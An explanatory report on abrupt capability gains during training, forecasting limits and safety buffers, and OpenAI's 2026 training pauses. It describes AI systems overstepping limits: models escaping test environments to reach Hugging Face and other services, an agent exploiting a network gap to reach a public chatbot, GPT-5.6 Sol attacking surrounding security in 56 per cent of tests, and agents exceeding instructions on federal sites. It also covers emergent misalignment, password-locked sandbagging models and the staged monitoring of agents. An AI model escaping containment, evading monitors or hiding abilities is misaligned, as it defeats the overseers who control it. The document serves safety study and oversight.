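This explains why the number of attempts per group, an ordinary setting, had such a large effect. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine out of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, three out of ten with groups of 64, and one out of ten with groups of 256. With 256 attempts per problem, a run covers 400 problems. About 20 of those involve a changed lock, so the model can learn the switch from at most about 20 groups.

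A flat score did not reliably predict the effect of more training. When the training games showed the switch in at most one decision in 232, none of 90 runs learned it. The researchers then gave 20 runs at the one-in-232 level four or eight times as much training, and 15 learned it, close to the 15.1 their calculation had predicted. They also continued 30 earlier runs that had not learned the switch, and 21 of those then did.

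Like an inverse multiplication plot, this count can show how close a system is to a sudden change. But the researchers had to know which skill to count, and they needed 400 runs to find the threshold, which also moved when they changed the training recipe. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a similar jump in a practical language model with 4 billion parameters. They invented a programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen it before. The original model solved none of the 100 test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because no attempt earned a reward.

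The team then gave partial credit for each check that a program passed. This raised the partial scores for about 100 steps, but almost no program passed every check. When the team went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, or about 350,000 attempts. It then rose sharply, and the trained model could solve the whole family of problems.

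As an alternative to partial credit, the team first trained the model on easier families of problems. This preparation affected the results in ways that would have been hard to guess. Training on an intermediate family about matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target problems, while training on one of similar difficulty about comparing numbers left the model stuck at a low score. On a harder family, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

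In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The success rate jumped to about 70 per cent near step 200. The model also went from solving almost none to solving 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box with gravity. It still failed on problems with an entirely different kind of motion.

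The researchers were deliberately teaching the skill, so the surprises were in its timing and extent. But even thorough testing of the original robot-sorting model would have given no sign that it could learn the skill within several hundred steps.

Whether reinforcement learning produces steady or sudden gains can depend on how the training problems vary in difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory for a simplified model that has to chain many reasoning steps together. The theory predicts smooth progress when problems range evenly from easy to hard, because success on each level makes the next one learnable. When there are large gaps in difficulty, it predicts long plateaus followed by jumps. The researchers saw the same contrast when they trained language models to multiply numbers of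 different lengths. Removing problems of medium difficulty from a training set could therefore turn steady progress into sudden progress.

The effect of training also depends on the starting checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of a model. Early checkpoints barely improved on arithmetic problems. Later ones improved when the training rewarded correct answers, and during mid-training large gains suddenly became possible even with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so those gains probably came from abilities the model already had.

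Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than bring out such abilities. In small artificial tasks, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach behaviour almost absent from the starting model, provided the reward was accurate and gave frequent feedback. Sun's results with partial credit are consistent with this finding. Either way, developers running experiments face much the same problem, because a training recipe that did little to one checkpoint may greatly change the next. Beryllium similarly had a much larger effect at the Kurchatov Institute in 1971 after the team rearranged the fuel.

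### Data mix, learning rate and batch size

Changes in the training data produced the clearest jumps outside reinforcement learning. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented biographies of people who do not exist and mixed them with ordinary web text. They then asked the trained models for details such as a person's birthplace or employer. These are the results for models with 70 million parameters, averaged over three seeds:

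| Share of biographies in the data | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A model with 410 million parameters had a sharper threshold. It learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30 per cent of the data, but answered 80 per cent of questions correctly when the share was 40 per cent. More training did not make up for too small a share. At 20 per cent, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. Similar thresholds appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in validation loss as well as accuracy.

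The proposed explanation for the jump is limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss most by using its parameters for web text, until the biographies become common enough that storing them reduces the loss more.

The change can be abrupt. At a 20 per cent share, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. The researchers then kept the share the same but used fewer people, so that each biography appeared more often. The model answered 39.8 per cent of questions about all 1.28 million people when trained on 720,000 biographies, but 1.2 per cent when trained on 800,000, which is 11 per cent more biographies.

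The effect extended beyond memorised facts. When the team mixed in examples of calculating the slope of a line, they found a similar threshold. A model that had seen fewer than 5 per cent of the possible problems could solve 60 per cent of them.

Still, the specialised data in these experiments made up a far larger share of the training mix than most specialised sources do in practice. Wikipedia, for instance, supplies less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens in one recent open model's pretraining data. The threshold also changed in a regular way as models grew, so a developer who knew what to measure might predict it.

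Learning rate and batch size made much less difference. Gu and colleagues varied the batch size fourfold and the peak learning rate sixteenfold, and the pattern stayed the same. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) reports sweeps over eight learning rates and five batch sizes in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model did not learn to tell whether ten chosen digits in a string of zeros and ones had an even or odd sum. Its best accuracy was 51.1 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Sweeps with no effect are probably more common than these papers suggest, because researchers have little reason to write about them.

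There is a theoretical reason to expect greater sensitivity in some cases. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats grokking as an escape from a poor solution in which the network is temporarily stuck. Random variation between batches eventually shakes it loose. In the paper's minimal model, the waiting time τ depends on the batch size B and the learning rate η:

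ln τ ∝ B/η

Because the relation is logarithmic, doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate roughly squares the waiting time. Leaving constants aside, a wait of 1,000 steps would become a million. If a real skill behaved this way, one run in a sweep could acquire it while runs with similar settings showed no sign of it by the end of training. The formula comes from a very simple network, and nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model.

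Training settings can also cause sudden losses of capability. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which a 3-billion-parameter model's reward abruptly collapsed. The timing depended on the learning rate, but at each rate the runs with three different seeds collapsed in the same batch, so an abrupt change can be quite repeatable.

A faulty checking program can reverse the direction of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines J as the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 70 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and wrong answers die out during training. If those shares are 40 and 50 per cent, J is −0.1 and wrong answers take over. The boundary at J = 0 is mathematically much like the one at k = 1. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced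 it, but crossing it made the model worse at its task.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour broadly. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in matched control experiments with similar training.

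Emergent misalignment also occurs in larger models and with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from question to question. They tried different learning schedules but found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well without the broad side effect.

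Emergent misalignment changes a model's behaviour rather than its capability. A model that recommends a reckless investment after fine-tuning could have described that investment beforehand, but it would normally have advised against it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a test that compares each model before and after fine-tuning, with separate results for capability and misalignment. Emergent misalignment does not by itself take a model over a capability threshold, but it could increase the danger from a model that has already crossed one.

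One explanation is that the fine-tuning activates a character the model could already play. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), narrow fine-tuning made 27.7 per cent of answers broadly misaligned. When the experimenters repeated the fine-tuning while removing one small set of patterns from the model's internal activity, the share fell to zero. Removing a random set of the same size left the share at 27.5 per cent.

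Researchers disagree about how sudden the change is. Earlier work reported a sharp transition during fine-tuning. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model but found no consistent transition in its parameters. At first, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model from a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The broad effect is well supported, but its apparent speed depended partly on an accidental difference in answer length.

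### Larger models and dangerous skills

None of these experiments found a dangerous capability appearing in an ordinary sweep, but this offers little reassurance because the researchers measured harmless skills such as addition, copying and solving puzzles. Their tests would not have detected that a run had become unexpectedly good at hacking.

Most of the models were also very small. Baherwani and colleagues say that their results on Pythia may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated skills. The experiments with hundreds of seeds used small models because training 200 large ones would be too expensive.

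The greater consistency of larger models could be misleading. In Zhao's and Baherwani's experiments, larger models reliably learned skills that smaller ones learned only by luck, but this is little evidence about harder skills just within a large model's reach. If the pattern continues at larger scales, the skills that vary most from run to run will be the newest ones, which for a leading model may include dangerous ones. This extrapolation is reasonable, but these researchers did not test it.

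Theory cannot yet locate capability thresholds in training. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) relates the probability that an AI system passes a critical point to the probability of very large harm. But its model assumes that such a point exists and that harm jumps there, and the paper has no data from training runs to locate it.

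## Forecasts of capability and the safety buffers built on them

Nobody can yet calculate when a model will cross a capability threshold, so developers train small models, measure them and extrapolate to larger ones. This extrapolation is the nearest AI counterpart to the inverse multiplication plot. Nuclear experimenters know from theory that the plotted line reaches zero at criticality, but AI developers have no such fixed point. They have to forecast a large model's loss from small runs, and then forecast its capabilities from that loss.

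### From small runs to loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and to the amount of text it learns from. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested the most widely used one:

L = ε + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here L is the loss, p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the constants to the results of small runs. The constant ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text is never perfectly predictable.

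The team fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked it against models of up to 268 million. Success depended mostly on how many hyperparameter combinations they tried at each size. They could see no law with 4 combinations and could not estimate one reliably with 16. The law was clear but imprecise with 64, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models need large sweeps because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

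Sweeps can therefore improve forecasts as well as produce surprises. The sweeps that improve a forecast most use tiny models, which take little compute and are very unlikely to learn anything dangerous. The team estimates that a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

A law that fits small runs well can still give a poor forecast for a much larger one. Suppose two researchers fit slightly different laws to the same results. The first gets L = 1.5 + 2.0/C^0.10 and the second gets L = 2.0 + 1.5/C^0.147, where C is the computation relative to the smallest run.

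| Computation | First law | Second law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

In these invented figures, the laws differ by at most 0.02 over the measured range, but by 0.20 at a scale 10,000 times beyond it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of their own runs, the fits also agreed near the data and then spread apart, because the estimates of ε varied widely.

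This affected a practical choice between two designs that place a network's normalisation layers (which keep its internal numbers in a workable range) at different points. One design did better at the sizes the team tested. The other appeared to overtake it at larger sizes when the team let each design have its own ε, but never when they assumed a shared ε.

Companies have made accurate long-range forecasts of loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a close prediction of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, based on runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Developers have less reason to publish failed forecasts, so this one success does not establish how often such forecasts work.

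### From loss to task scores

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of its computation. The forecast assumed that, averaged over the problems,

−log(pass rate) = α/Cᵏ

where C is the training computation and α and k are constants. The company recorded its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. The others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

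The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because nobody can estimate a trend from scores that are all zero. When a developer is worried about a dangerous new skill, the small models usually fail at it every time.

Later work has found that task forecasts often fail even on ordinary tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve, y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is the loss and y the score. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On others, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

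Small differences in method could also change the trend. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used some of the same training text, but one offered fewer answer choices. On a reading test, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other group found one across a wider range. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training sets looked better.

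The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of experiments, and better methods may raise it. Companies' own forecasts may fail less often than the remaining 61 per cent suggests, since a company can choose tasks that it knows to be predictable, although it has no such choice over which dangerous skills it needs to forecast.

Loss predicts a model's abilities better when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or hyperparameters. In their own check, both designs followed a single trend on several easy tests. A developer sweeping learning rates could therefore use the loss to spot an unusually capable run. This method fails when the data change, and it may also fail for a skill a model has just begun to learn, as the split scores in the 80 runs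 by Zhao and colleagues suggest.

### How far test scores understate ability

Even a perfect forecast of a test score could understate what a model can do, because the score depends on how hard the testers try. A user may later get better results by giving the model better tools, letting it work for longer, running it many times or fine-tuning it.

Repetition alone can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a task. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64 per cent for 20 attempts and 99 per cent for 100. An attacker who can check each result needs only one success, so a score based on single attempts understates the risk.

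Models also perform better when they can work for longer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) that models got up to 59 per cent further when they could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and obtaining them required no special skill from the person running the model. A token limit in a test therefore limits how much ability the test can reveal.

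In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed published work on improving models through tools, prompts, supporting software, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. Most techniques had the same effect as more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The estimates come from benchmarks that other researchers had often chosen to show a technique at its best, so the average gain on a new task may be smaller.

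To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability fully, and sometimes unlocked skills that the demonstrations had not covered. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations. Testers who only write prompts may therefore miss an ability that a small amount of training would bring out. The result is less reassuring about abilities the model has yet to learn, like the robot-sorting skill in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

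Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of what a model can do, a limitation similar to that of the neutron counters at Vinca in 1958. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. It wanted a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on mistakes it had seen the model make and partly on information from Anthropic.

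### Alert thresholds and test intervals

The safety buffer between the score that triggers an alert and the capability threshold must cover both errors in a test and progress before the next test. It must be wider if the company tests less often, models improve faster, or the company's elicitation is weaker.

The first frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from the same year, required them after every fourfold rise and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal of testing at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

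Anthropic also set its buffer at a sixfold difference in effective compute. A model that just missed the alert could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5. That margin had to cover every mistake in the forecast and the testing. If Davidson and colleagues are right that many techniques are worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, one technique the testers overlooked could exceed it. Testing every three months partly addressed this problem, because the company could try new techniques on an old model.

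An earlier edition of METR's comparison lists full elicitation and the timing of tests among the elements common to the frameworks of the time. The companies have since moved away from simple compute intervals:

- Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025. It sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level, and it may test more often or lower the alerts if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.
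- Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, introduced public risk reports every three to six months. A revision in July set a threshold for the pace of AI research itself.
- OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and a closer investigation can follow. It applies to new or updated deployments, including important agents used only inside the company.

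These arrangements are more flexible but harder for an outsider to check. Anyone who knew a model's effective compute could tell whether Anthropic had missed a fourfold interval, but deciding whether progress has become too fast for a buffer requires judgment. OpenAI's focus on deployments also suits a routine sweep poorly, since most models in a sweep are never deployed.

Google DeepMind used a safety buffer in 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the company's first level of cyber risk. A model at that level could help substantially with high-impact attacks and cut an attacker's costs tenfold or more. The company concluded that the model had not reached the level, but that a revision within the next few months might. It therefore sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place. The alert gave the company time to prepare,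 as a buffer is meant to, but it would have been less useful if the next revision had improved much faster than expected.

### Growth during a three-month gap

METR measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the growth over t months is

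2^(t/3.6)

which is about 1.8 for a gap of three months. Suppose a company decides that a horizon of 100 hours is its threshold for stronger safeguards. This number is invented, and no company uses the time horizon in quite this way. To be sure of an alert before a model on the trend crosses the threshold, the company would have to set the alert at 56 hours or less.

| Case | Growth since the last test | Highest safe alert |
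|---|---|---|
| Tests one month apart | 1.2 | 82 hours |
| Tests three months apart | 1.8 | 56 hours |
| Tests six months apart | 3.2 | 31 hours |
| Tests three months apart, and the new model is seven months ahead of trend | 6.9 | 14 hours |

The last row is based on a real case. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. If an earlier model was on trend at the last test, three months of ordinary progress and a seven-month jump make ten months of progress between tests. Exploits may improve at a different rate from METR's tasks, so the factor of 6.9 is only illustrative. But at any steady rate of progress, a buffer designed for three months would be too small for ten.

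A company could set its alert low enough to cover such a jump, but on METR's trend the alert would then come ten months before an ordinary model reached the threshold, and the company would have to work under premature precautions for those months. Criticality analysts make a similar trade-off when they choose an administrative margin. However, they can calculate k for each mishap they think of, whereas nobody had a way to calculate Mythos Preview's lead in advance.

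A general measure of progress may also fail to show a jump in one skill. METR tested Mythos 5 two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. The assessments of the two models cover different tasks, so they do not conflict, but they suggest that a company should use cyber tests to set its cyber alert.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but he doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a step change in advance. METR (2026) had judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. Testers can recognise such a step once the model exists, but they need a forecast to act before it happens.

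Faster research shrinks any buffer that a company has set in months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. If the doubling time in the example fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 months, a three-month gap would allow growth by a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.8.

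Anthropic's July policy sets its threshold for AI research at this kind of doubling in pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

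Some writers think the benchmark trends exaggerate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. For messy research projects, a three-month gap may therefore allow less growth than the table shows. Naam's comparison is less reassuring about the exploitation of software flaws, which is closer to a benchmark task because the attacker can tell at once whether the attack has worked.

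### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers track progress and compare models across companies by perplexity, a more basic measure than task scores (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The logarithm of a model's perplexity is its loss. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements, although they would help competitors judge the company's position.

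Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that developers may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

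A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining without any elicitation, and the scale has no ceiling like the one METR hit with its 38 tasks. A limit on perplexity would also account for better algorithms, which a limit on computation would not.

But the numbers are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another divides it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks better per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment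 would be easy. The choice of test text still matters because Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide.

A commenter on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities they cared about. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, however capable it was otherwise. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

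Perplexity covers only pretraining, which is the more serious difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that in OpenAI's figures perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before answering. Perplexity improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz still considers it a useful measure and wants other companies to publish theirs.

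*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted the reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Under such a limit, progress would therefore have continued at 52 per cent of its usual speed (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). The estimate could be too low, because companies facing a real limit would put more effort into later training.

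On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds, each with safeguards that a developer would have to demonstrate before going further. Perplexity would be one measure among several, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check.

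Perplexity would be most useful in sweeps of pretraining settings, because the data stay the same and developers already track the loss. It would give little warning in reinforcement learning, where small models have shown some of the most abrupt gains and training starts from a checkpoint whose perplexity the developer has already measured.

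## What AI laboratories experienced and changed in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice halted part of its training because a model under development had bypassed its restrictions. Between the two halts, it found that another unreleased model might have reached a capability threshold. By November, it had rules on who may approve a large training run, who may block one and how quickly a run must stop.

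| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Models in internal tests reach outside systems, and OpenAI pauses some training |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the pause and extends its monitoring |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
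| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI stops the run |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for frontier training runs |
| 1 October | The wider pause ends |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its safeguards for each stage of a model's life |

### A threshold met before release

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests got out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on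 its latest models intended for release. OpenAI described these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Astra was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that the model might be Critical, and announced this the next day. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the pause. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

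The July pause followed something models had already done, whereas the restrictions on Astra followed test results, which is how a capability threshold is supposed to work. OpenAI took 25 more days to conclude that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, work on the model would have continued under the old precautions in the meantime.

Astra shows that a model can reach its developer's highest capability threshold while still in development, but it is weak evidence that models cross thresholds suddenly. OpenAI described what Astra could do when tested but did not identify the training run or settings change that produced this ability, so it may have grown steadily between tests.

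### The largest run and the smaller ones

When OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead so the company could study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and collect evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. The large run restarted on 28 August, but on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

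The large run probably went ahead of the small ones for practical reasons, even though the small runs were supposed to prepare the way for it. OpenAI had to move each kind of work into a more secure environment, and it gave priority to safety and alignment research. A large run is a single job that many engineers watch, while small experiments may use many different tools and pieces of code, each of which someone has to check.

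Some of the evidence came from a test modelled on the July incident. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

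A large difference between two models on the same test is informative, but only about the behaviour that OpenAI had thought to test for. Less than three weeks later, an internal research model got past its restrictions during a quite different task.

Smaller runs can test whether an isolated environment blocks network traffic and whether a monitor raises an alarm, because those safeguards are much the same for runs of any size. They are less useful for predicting what a larger run will learn, as the experiments on small models showed.

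### Unmonitored work and the cost of monitoring

Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in use by its own staff and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. It considered these the most dangerous kinds of work, because they could combine a strong model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor every other training run in which a model used tools, or all other inference with tools. (Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its parameters.)

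The July incident began in an evaluation, an activity that was not on the list of priorities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full capabilities. Such an evaluation resembles a critical experiment because testers have to let the models use a dangerous ability to measure it. A company that monitors only its training runs will miss incidents that begin in evaluations.

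The new monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

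OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing being monitored, though the figure varies widely between types of work. For a sweep of 50 reinforcement learning runs, each using 100 processor-hours of inference, monitoring would add 1,000 processor-hours. If the team could not exceed the original 5,000 processor-hours, it could complete 41 monitored runs instead of 50. This overhead is substantial but would not make sweeps impractical. Because it applies only to inference, monitoring would raise a run's total computing by 14 per cent if inference made up 70 per cent of that total.

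The monitoring rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's inference with tools. The rule covers short experiments as well as long ones, because it depends on the model's capability and access to tools. Its weak point is a model that starts below Sol's level and passes it during training. The rule would apply from then on, but someone would have to test the model to know that it had passed that level.

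### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent (a model that takes actions with tools) on search tasks. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. The run's rewards already penalised such escapes, but OpenAI stopped the run permanently and planned a new one with additional alignment training.

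According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case for the run, a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, until 1 October. It wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to search for others by attacking its own system.

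OpenAI's own report links the pause to the training run of 20 September, but some news coverage connected it with different events. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. In these, its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites, apparently without exposing any private information. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the September run as a separate incident and reports in its headline that the company's "kill switch" failed.

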